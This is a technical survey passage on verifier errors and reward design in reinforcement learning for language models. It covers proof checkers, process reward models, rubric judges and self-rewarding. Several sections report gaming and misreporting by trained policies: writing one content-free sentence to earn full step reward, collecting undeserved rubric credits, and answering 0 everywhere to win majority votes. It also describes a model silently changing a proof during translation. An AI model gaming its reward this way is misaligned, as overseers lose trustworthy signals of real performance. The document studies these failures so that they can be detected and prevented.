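Auditing a verifier requires information from outside the training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the prompts, responses and rewards recorded during training are identical whether the accepted responses are right or wrong. No monitoring program that uses only this record can detect the errors, however much data it has, because the record's only evidence of correctness is the verifier's own verdict.

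Before training, developers can fuzz the verifier by feeding it many deliberately awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated many flawed responses to simple tasks and ran them through both the verifier under test and a stricter one. Any response that only the first verifier accepts should be inspected. One deliberately faulty mathematics verifier accepted the right number anywhere in the response, and it passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and tightening the numerical comparison reduced it to zero. Stricter rules can also reject more right answers, so the same test should include rewrites that preserve the meaning, like Xin's. It should count crashes separately, since one of Xin's four verifiers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the inputs.

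Fuzzing finds only the faults that someone thought to look for, so the next step is to label a sample of the policy's own responses by hand. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) replaced its initial verifier tests with this method. A team member with graduate training in the subject judged 101 responses that the verifiers had accepted and 76 that they had rejected, and the team traced none of the disagreements to a faulty verifier. Sampling both groups is important because a sample of accepted responses cannot reveal false negatives.

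The labels still have to be converted into error rates. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of all responses, and a person finds that 5% of the accepted ones are wrong and 10% of the rejected ones are right. Then 3% of all responses are wrong but accepted, and 4% are right but rejected. In total, 39% are wrong and 61% are right, so the false-positive rate is 3/39 = 7.7%, the false-negative rate is 4/61 = 6.6%, and $J$ is 0.86. If a person finds no errors among 100 accepted responses, up to about 3% of accepted responses could be wrong.

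Because the policy changes during training, developers need to repeat the labeling and compare the average reward with the share of responses that are correct. How this difference changes is more informative than its size. In Zhang's experiment, the reward was too high by a roughly constant amount, and accuracy on new tasks did not suffer. In Huang and colleagues' run with the fine-tuned verifier, the reward and real accuracy diverged after about 450 steps, a sign that the policy had found a trigger. A hundred labels per check are enough to detect a difference growing from 8 to 25 points, but not from 8 to 10.

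The most common fault found in an audit is not always the most urgent to fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many false positives from their multiplication verifier, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 points. The more effective repair stopped the verifier from accepting wrong answers that the model was already giving to many different questions. Zhang's method can find such errors before training with little compute. It takes 16 responses per task from the untrained model and looks for programs that pass the ordinary tests but fail a larger set. The tasks it flagged were largely the ones on which the policy later earned undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

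## Grading reasoning steps, proofs and open-ended writing

A verifier that compares final answers does not check how the model reached them, and it cannot grade a proof or an essay. In these cases, developers usually have another language model grade the steps, the whole argument or the writing, and that model's mistakes become part of the reward.

### How often a right answer hides wrong steps

A model can reach a right answer through a wrong argument, for example when two errors cancel. This seems to be rare in problems with many possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' solutions on MATH-500 with reference solutions, and found that the answer and the steps were almost always both correct or both incorrect. In the same kind of test on choosing the better of two responses, models often chose correctly but gave a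 faulty reason.

The number of possible answers explains the contrast. Suppose a model understands 60% of the pairs it judges and guesses on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. With a thousand possible answers, guessing would add almost nothing to its accuracy. A reward for the final answer is therefore better evidence of sound steps in a calculation than in a yes/no question. The result for MATH-500 may be somewhat too favorable, because models that grade reasoning tend to overlook errors.

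Proof problems differ because they already state the conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often call invalid proofs valid even when the flaws are obvious.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution. The most direct way to build one is to have people label the steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 such labels for solutions to competition problems. They then had a model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the best score. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. They did not train a policy on the scores.

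The cheaper method labels steps using sampled continuations instead of people. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times and counts how often the result matches the answer key. If six of eight continuations from step 2 are right but only one of eight from step 3 is, step 3 probably contains a mistake. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) labeled steps this way and used the labels in reinforcement learning, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 28.6% to 33.0% on the MATH benchmark. The labels measure how likely the model is to succeed from a given point, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label if the model usually corrects it later, and a correct but difficult step gets a bad one if the model cannot continue from it. The method also requires a problem with a known answer.

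Developers still have to combine the step scores into a reward. Pan and colleagues write the objective as the expected sum over steps, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k R_k\big]$. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. Their sum is 2.6, and adding a fifth step that has no content but scores 0.9 raises it to 3.5, so a plain sum rewards padding. Using only the last step's score gives 0.7, which doesn't reflect the error in the third step. Using the minimum gives 0.2, which does, but a response that makes no claims would also avoid a low minimum.

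### When step scores reward the look of reasoning

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only the scores from a process reward model. In one case they used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which predicts the chance of success, and took its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

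To see what the policy had learned, they had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The policy's average score on these problems was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. Rewording lowered the trained policy's score to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43%, of the 0.395 gain from training. The other 57% survived but cannot have been mostly sound reasoning, because so few answers were right.

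When the reward was the minimum step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first wrong step, the policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so it earned a reward of 1.0, while accuracy fell to zero.

These reward models looked better in tests on stored solutions. Rewording changed the average score by at most 0.02, which suggests that style hardly matters, whereas the 43% appeared only after training had favored wording that scores well. The comparison is inexact because the stored-solution tests used the larger 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. Some weaknesses were visible before training, though. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the larger Skywork model's score by just 0.15 on average, and deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's by 0.07. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not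 Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had already found that removing the problem statement barely changed the scores of leading reward models, while altering numbers or interrupting the argument changed them a lot. It concludes that the scores measure whether a solution is coherent, and a solution to the wrong problem can also be coherent.

A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can solve very few AIME problems, so it had little chance to raise its score by reasoning better. The experiment shows that these scores can rise without real progress, but a stronger policy on easier problems might gain more, as the one in *Math-Shepherd* did. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested step rewards from a language-model judge, from rules that matched intermediate values and from the model's uncertainty, using three model sizes and two datasets. None helped, and any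 signal that looked plausible was specific to one kind of task.

### What a formal proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs so that a small trusted program can check every inference. If the program accepts a proof that uses no placeholders or extra axioms, the theorem follows from its definitions. A policy can't get an invalid proof accepted by making it sound persuasive, which makes Lean an attractive verifier for training.

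Lean's pass-or-fail result is also a sparse reward. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) points out that a proof failing at the last step gets the same zero reward as a hopeless one. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) addresses this by splitting each proof into tactics, the individual commands that make it up, and using Lean's error messages to score them. If the third of five tactics fails, the first two can still earn credit, without anyone having to label steps. However, a valid tactic does not necessarily help complete the proof.

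Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to check that the statement matches the original problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The formal version must include the condition that the set is not empty, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Without that condition the statement is false, so no proof exists and the policy gets no reward however well it reasons. The opposite error makes a statement too easy to prove. In the theorem, a single point $x$ has a value at least as high as that of every point $y$. Swapping the order of the quantifiers gives the claim that for every $y$ there is some $x$ with a value at least as high, which is trivially true because $x$ can be $y$ itself. A policy would then get full reward for proving nothing of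 interest. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formal statements written by a leading translation model changed the meaning of the original.

Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, Lean can accept the translation of a wrong proof, because the model translating it may correct the error. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result.

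Bastounis and his coauthors found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another, but the closest result in the Lean code needs $m+5$ and has a slightly different proof. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the Lean check does not verify the written proof's intermediate steps. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so it does not rule out reliable translation of most ordinary ones.

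A reward based only on whether an AI model's Lean translation of a written proof compiles would therefore have given the wrong factorization full marks. *LeanPRM* (2026), which labels proofs to train a step-by-step verifier, also requires a reviewing model to confirm that the written steps match the Lean code. The verifier's reward uses two separate fractions, the share of correct steps it labels correct and the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. If a proof has 19 correct steps and one incorrect step, a verifier that labels every step correct is right about 95% of them but scores zero on the second fraction.

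*LeanSide* (2026) uses Lean to check people's written proofs. In an expert review of 137 proofs from its user studies, the system rarely accepted a wrong or incomplete proof. But it rejected 27% of the 56 fully correct proofs, marking 11 as wrong and 4 as incomplete. In the experiments on verifier errors described earlier, false negatives like these did much less damage than false positives.

### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

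Most mathematicians write in prose, and many problems have no formal version. Instead of translating proofs into a formal language, a language model can grade them as a human would. To build such a grader, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write attempts, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with small gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained the grader by reinforcement learning with the reward $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the grader's score and $s$ is the mathematician's.

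This reward has the same weakness as any final-answer reward, because a grader can earn it by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that doesn't exist. The researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's assessment. The average quality of the first grader's critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores stayed as accurate.

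The policy that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. Its reward, apart from a check on the format, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_Y$ and $s$ both denote the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the policy gives its own proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of its self-analysis. A perfect proof with an accurate self-analysis earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the policy scores it 0 and explains the failure well, and nothing if the policy scores it 1. A proof worth 0.5 earns up to 0.62 if the policy scores it accurately, and at most 0.50 if the policy scores it 1. Accurate self-scoring raises the reward in every case, but a high reward still requires a better proof.

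As the policy improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers had the grader analyze each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. If a flaw was confirmed, it determined the label. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof was labeled correct. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones. The finished system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own grader. Producing the proofs required a search over many drafts, with 64 analyses of each.

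Two later systems suggest that the recipe carries over to other models. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small proof-writing model on grades from GPT-OSS-20B, which was chosen partly for its speed and given a grading scheme for each problem. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) largely adopted the DeepSeek reward for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra but dropped the part for self-analysis. The resulting system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

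The official marks also provided a test of the graders. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both gave the proofs a total of about 32 points, compared with the official 30. The difference came entirely from problems 3 and 6, for which the submitted proofs earned one point each. The overestimate is small, but both sets of graders made it on the same two proofs, so adding more models to the jury would not have helped.

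Graders do worse on advanced material. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level that experts had marked. The last column below is $J$, the share of the learning signal that remains after the grader's errors.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 0.52 |
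| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 0.34 |

These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which an automatic verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, so error rates on ordinary proofs should be lower. Graders sometimes reached the correct verdict without finding the flaw. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation agreed with the experts' on only 55.1% of them.

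One remedy is to grade each proof eight times and accept it only if all eight verdicts are favorable. If the verdicts were independent, Claude Opus 4.8 would accept 75% of valid proofs and 2% of invalid ones, a large improvement. GPT-5.5 would accept almost no invalid proofs, but only 15% of valid ones. Requiring unanimity therefore suits a lenient grader. But repeated verdicts from the same model are not independent, so more invalid proofs are accepted than these figures suggest. Kong and colleagues combined unanimity with a grader trained on about 2,000 expert annotations. Because most of the annotated proofs were wrong, they added 1,200 repaired proofs to keep the grader from learning to reject everything. The grader's balanced score on held-out proofs was 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5.

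### Scoring with a rubric

For medical advice, reports and other writing, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, based on a reference answer. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

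$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights are set at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are phrased as errors that the response avoids.

Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen, and an invented rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
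| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about another painkiller | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how the two drugs interact | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids telling the user to stop the blood thinner | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 2.0/2.9 = 0.69 |

Response B gets the higher reward despite giving dangerous advice, because two minor merits outweigh a serious error in the weighted sum. Developers can raise the weight of the pitfall or make avoiding it a condition for any reward. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which avoids fixed weights but makes the mark harder to explain.

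One study trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Training on a judge's plain mark from 1 to 10 gave a score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric written without one raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on the reference answer gave 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. Much of the benefit therefore came from the information in the reference answer. A rubric with the same criteria for every prompt did worse than one written for the prompt. In a separate experiment on science questions, rubrics raised the score on a multiple-choice test by at most 7% relative to the plain mark, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may favor a policy trained on them.

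Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that deduct points for spurious steps even when the final answer is right.

### How policies exploit rubrics

Splitting quality into criteria makes a judge's errors easier to find, but the policy can still exploit those errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained the same policy with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies rechecked the criteria that the training judge had marked as newly satisfied. On medical prompts, the share that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

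About a third of the undeserved credits were for meeting only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required side effects. Another third were for claims the response only implied, and the rest were for text on roughly the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

A better judge cannot fix a rubric that leaves things out. When the three models compared responses using the rubric, they chose the policy trained with the strong judge over the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained one on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less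 than 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than to anticipate every way an answer can be misleading or bloated.

The policy's score on HealthBench kept rising throughout training with the strong judge, even as its responses became worse by these other measures. HealthBench could not reveal the problem because its own rubrics put 76% of their weight on things a response should include. This casts some doubt on the gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported, because they also tested on HealthBench and used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judgments also come from language models, which may have their own length biases. They also trained only once in each setting.

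In practice, nobody knows a judge's biases in advance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a certain feature. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which initially scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset led to reward hacking. The policy began to exploit a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good responses. On a dataset of detailed instructions, this took 116 steps for favored words and 478 for self-praise. As training makes good responses more frequent, it also makes their common features more frequent, even before the bonus has much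 effect.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the criteria but leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a template written to satisfy particular criteria is rewarded less reliably. *RubricArmor* (2026) imitates a policy that tries to exploit a rubric, then repairs the rubric's defects before training begins. Other methods revise the criteria during training in response to the policy's behavior.

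Stopping training in time can also limit the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, this measure peaked midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in quality as judged by the three models, while the training reward continued to rise. The method needs no outside judge, but it can't detect faults in the rubric itself.

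### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Many datasets contain good answers that are too long or varied for a program to compare. Developers can still use them by asking how well the policy's reasoning predicts the reference answer. The policy reads a prompt $p$ and writes its reasoning $z$. A program then calculates the probability that the policy would continue with the reference answer $a^*$, and the reward is either this probability or its logarithm:

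$$R_{\text{prob}} = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z), \qquad R_{\log} = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z)$$

The first version equals the chance that the policy would produce exactly that answer, which a simple verifier measures by sampling. This works for an answer such as "42" but not for a paragraph. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.55, the answer's probability rises to about $10^{-52}$, which is still too small to affect training. Its natural logarithm rises clearly, from −139 to −120.

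*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards using two models with 3 billion parameters each. On mathematics problems with short answers, they all worked about as well as right-or-wrong rewards from a verifier. When the Llama model always chose the most likely next token, it solved 42.7% of MATH problems after training with right-or-wrong rewards, 44.2% with the probability and 43.3% with the logarithm. When it sampled its answers at random according to their probabilities, it solved 34.7% with the logarithm and 41.4% with each of the other two. The logarithm gave a much lower perplexity, 2.2 compared with 13.9 for right-or-wrong rewards, because it heavily penalizes the policy for giving the right answer almost no chance.

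Training on written proofs with the logarithmic reward cut the Llama model's reasoning from an average of 474 tokens to about 9, most of them formatting. The model then predicted the reference proofs with a perplexity of 3.04, the same as a model fine-tuned on them without any reasoning. With the plain probability as the reward, the model kept its long reasoning only because it learned nothing, and its perplexity stayed at 3.62.

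The collapse happened partly because shorter reasoning went with better predictions at the start of training, so the reward favored cutting it. Penalizing brevity kept the text longer but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention that another team, using a related reward, eventually beat plain fine-tuning with about ten times as much training, so the collapse may not be inevitable. A more basic limitation is that the reward measures similarity to one particular text, so a correct proof by a different method gets no credit for being correct. As in pretraining, the many easy tokens in a long answer can also outweigh the few on which the argument depends.

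### Letting the model grade itself

Some rewards need neither a reference answer nor an outside judge. In majority voting, the policy answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Another method rewards self-certainty, which is high when the policy puts most of the probability on a few possible next tokens.

Agreement among sampled answers is useful evidence because right answers coincide while wrong ones are often scattered, but the most common answer can still be wrong. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. With enough samples, the vote picks the right answer and training strengthens it. If the percentages are swapped, training strengthens the wrong answer until the policy stops giving the right one.

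Suppose that 60 of 100 questions are of the first kind and 40 are of the second. Average accuracy starts at 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 30% = 36%. If training continues until the policy always gives the majority answer, accuracy rises to 60%. Despite this gain, the policy has learned no new facts, and it can no longer answer the 40 questions of the second kind, which it used to get right 30% of the time. Every answer now agrees with the majority, so the advantages are zero and learning stops.

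This matches the theory that Kwiatkowski and colleagues summarize. Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that self-rewarding can only make a model more likely to give good answers that the base model could already produce. The limit is the base model's pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. In the example, the policy could originally solve all 100 questions given enough attempts, but voting made it reliable on only 60 of them.

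Longer training can make the policy worse. A policy can agree with itself perfectly by giving the same answer to every question, and it can be very certain of each next token by repeating a stock phrase. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), by Shafayat and colleagues, found that training on majority votes improved reasoning at first. With longer training, the policy learned to maximize agreement regardless of correctness, and accuracy collapsed suddenly. The self-analysis in DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids this because a separately trained grader scores it. Shao and colleagues found that a model not trained with these scores tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the outside grader easily found the flaws.

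## Learning from few tasks and one mark per attempt

Even a perfect verifier gives the policy little information, because it usually marks a long attempt only as a pass or a fail. Researchers disagree about how much this limits learning, and some models improve a great deal from a handful of problems.

### The information in one attempt

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares pretraining with reinforcement learning by the information each provides, measured in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11, and late in pretraining, a model that has read the preceding text needs only about 3. In reinforcement learning, the model receives at most 1 bit after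 each complete attempt. Ord assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt for early reasoning models and a million for long tasks with tools, which in pretraining would provide about 30,000 bits and 3 million bits.

An attempt yields a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a success rate of 1%, a success gives 6.64 bits of information and a failure gives 0.014 bits, so the average attempt gives 0.08 bits. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares this with showing the model the right answer, which gives $-\log_2 p$ bits every time, where $p$ is the success rate.

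| Success rate | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer | Groups of eight attempts with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 9.97 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.64 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.32 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 92% |

The last column applies to GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that all eight attempts fail is $0.99^8$, or 92%.

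These figures also assume the verifier is right. The rule-based checker discussed earlier rejects 10.4% of right answers, so at a success rate of 50% its verdict gives 0.75 bits of information about whether an answer is correct. A verdict from the language model that accepts a third of wrong answers gives only 0.2 bits.

### Why sparse feedback can still work

Ord treats his numbers as upper limits on what a model could learn. He also points out that information differs in value. Whether a model succeeds at a task always matters for that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly matters. He guesses that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, but that the shortage of information leaves its abilities narrow.

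*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026), an essay, goes further and treats the sparse signal as an advantage. Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to nearly always completing it within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and improvement is often visible after ten. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts provides a loss on every token but works less well. According to the essay, this is because most of the information in next-token prediction concerns details that do not affect success, so it acts as noise. In the 200-token solution described earlier, the decisive digit barely affected the average loss, whereas a pass-or-fail reward depends on the other 199 tokens only if they change the result.

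The essay describes itself as speculative and assumes a perfectly specified reward. Its argument also implies that a few well-aimed bits can make only a small correction to a model already close to succeeding, and could not teach a model a language from scratch. This limit is why developers add worked examples of the desired behavior before reinforcement learning. The essay and Ord therefore agree more than they first appear to, since both predict large gains on the rewarded tasks and little elsewhere.

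Low information per token means that every improvement takes more tokens, but it does not by itself make progress slow down over time. The information per token falls further only if attempts keep getting longer, as they do when developers move on to longer tasks.

### Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty

Judging by the table, developers could use fewer attempts by training on tasks that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. At a success rate of 1%, they need about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one group with any signal. At 50%, nearly every group has some signal.

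In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt every problem 16 times before training and kept only the problems it solved between 1 and 15 times. Whether this filter keeps a hard problem depends on luck, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts, which removes the problem. The selection also goes out of date as the model improves.

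Other methods select tasks during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes three. DAPO generates extra groups and discards those without a signal, which works but wastes the discarded attempts. GRESO uses each task's history to skip tasks that are likely to produce such groups. SPEED-RL makes a few trial attempts at each task, then makes the rest of its attempts on moderately difficult ones. Yu and colleagues warn that concentrating on the most informative tasks may weaken learning on rare ones.

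Selection cannot create a signal for a task that the policy never solves. Developers can start with easier versions of the task and raise the difficulty as the policy improves. *Bits per sample* describes this approach as often essential in reinforcement learning but not especially helpful in pretraining. Developers can also give more detailed feedback on failed attempts.

### Training on eight problems

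Rahman and colleagues tested how few problems are enough, using training sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion, and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. The Qwen2.5-Math models had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. The problems came from mathematics, science and two kinds of algorithmic puzzle. The researchers call the puzzles the graph domain and expected them to be rare in pretraining text.

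With eight problems, every batch contained eight copies of each, and the policy generated eight responses to each copy. It therefore made 64 attempts at each problem per step, or about 19,000 over 300 steps. Rahman and colleagues call the reward saturated once it reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. For each model trained on eight mathematics problems, the table gives the improvement up to that step, in percentage points. MATH-500 and AMC test mathematics, and SCP-Hard tests science.

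| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 | AMC | SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

When the small runs saturated, models trained on 2,048 mathematics problems did no better on the mathematics tests than the models from those runs. For the Qwen models, the number of problems hardly mattered in mathematics and science even with further training. The Llama models quickly learned to answer the eight problems and then mostly stopped improving. They needed at least 512 problems for a substantial gain. The Qwen model's results also depended on the number of problems when it was trained on the graph puzzles, so the difference isn't simply between the two companies' models. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to how much relevant text each model had already been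 trained on.

They conclude that a long period of rising reward predicts useful learning. The table supports this between Qwen and Llama but not between the two Qwen models, since the one that saturated sooner gained more on MATH-500. The eight problems probably did not teach much mathematics either, because eight science problems raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH-500 score by 32.3 points, as much as eight mathematics problems did. Training more likely taught the model to use what it already knew, or simply to present answers in the required form. The Llama models, unlike the Qwen models, had instruction training, so they probably had less to gain from better formatting.

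### Wrong answer keys and self-generated rewards

Rahman and colleagues also used 2,048 problems and replaced some of the reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the reference answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with correct ones. The Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama got worse in those subjects when 50% or more were wrong, as did Qwen on the graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whether the reference answers were right or wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing them.

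Rewards the model generated for itself were less dependable. Training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, and majority voting worked only for the mathematical Qwen model. In one run, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave a final answer of 0. It had learned to answer 0 to different questions, so all its attempts agreed and earned the full reward.

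### Reasoning that supports the answer

To explain why some models memorize, Rahman and colleagues measured faithfulness, meaning whether a response's reasoning supports its final answer. OpenAI's o3 model labeled each response 1 if the reasoning justified the answer, ½ if it had substantial gaps, and 0 if it did not support the answer. A wrong answer can score 1 if it follows from the reasoning, and a right one can score 0 if it does not. o3 labeled 16 responses to each of eight training problems at each checkpoint.

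In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. In the other two domains, models with similar rates of faithful reasoning differed widely in how well they learned, so faithfulness alone does not predict success. The researchers therefore also measured how varied the faithful responses were, and found the most variety in the models that learned best.

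Their finding that variety without faithfulness is uninformative depends on an unusual measure. They sort the responses into $K$ groups by method, calculate the effective number of groups $N_{\text{eff}}$ from the groups' sizes, and score diversity as $(N_{\text{eff}}-1)/(K-1)$. This score measures how evenly the responses are spread across methods, not how many methods there are. Sixteen responses split evenly between two methods score 1. If twelve use one method and the other four each use a different one, the score is only 0.37, although the model has found five methods. Two other language models checked the faithfulness labels on only 16 responses and agreed fairly well with o3 (kappas of 0.75 and 0.65).

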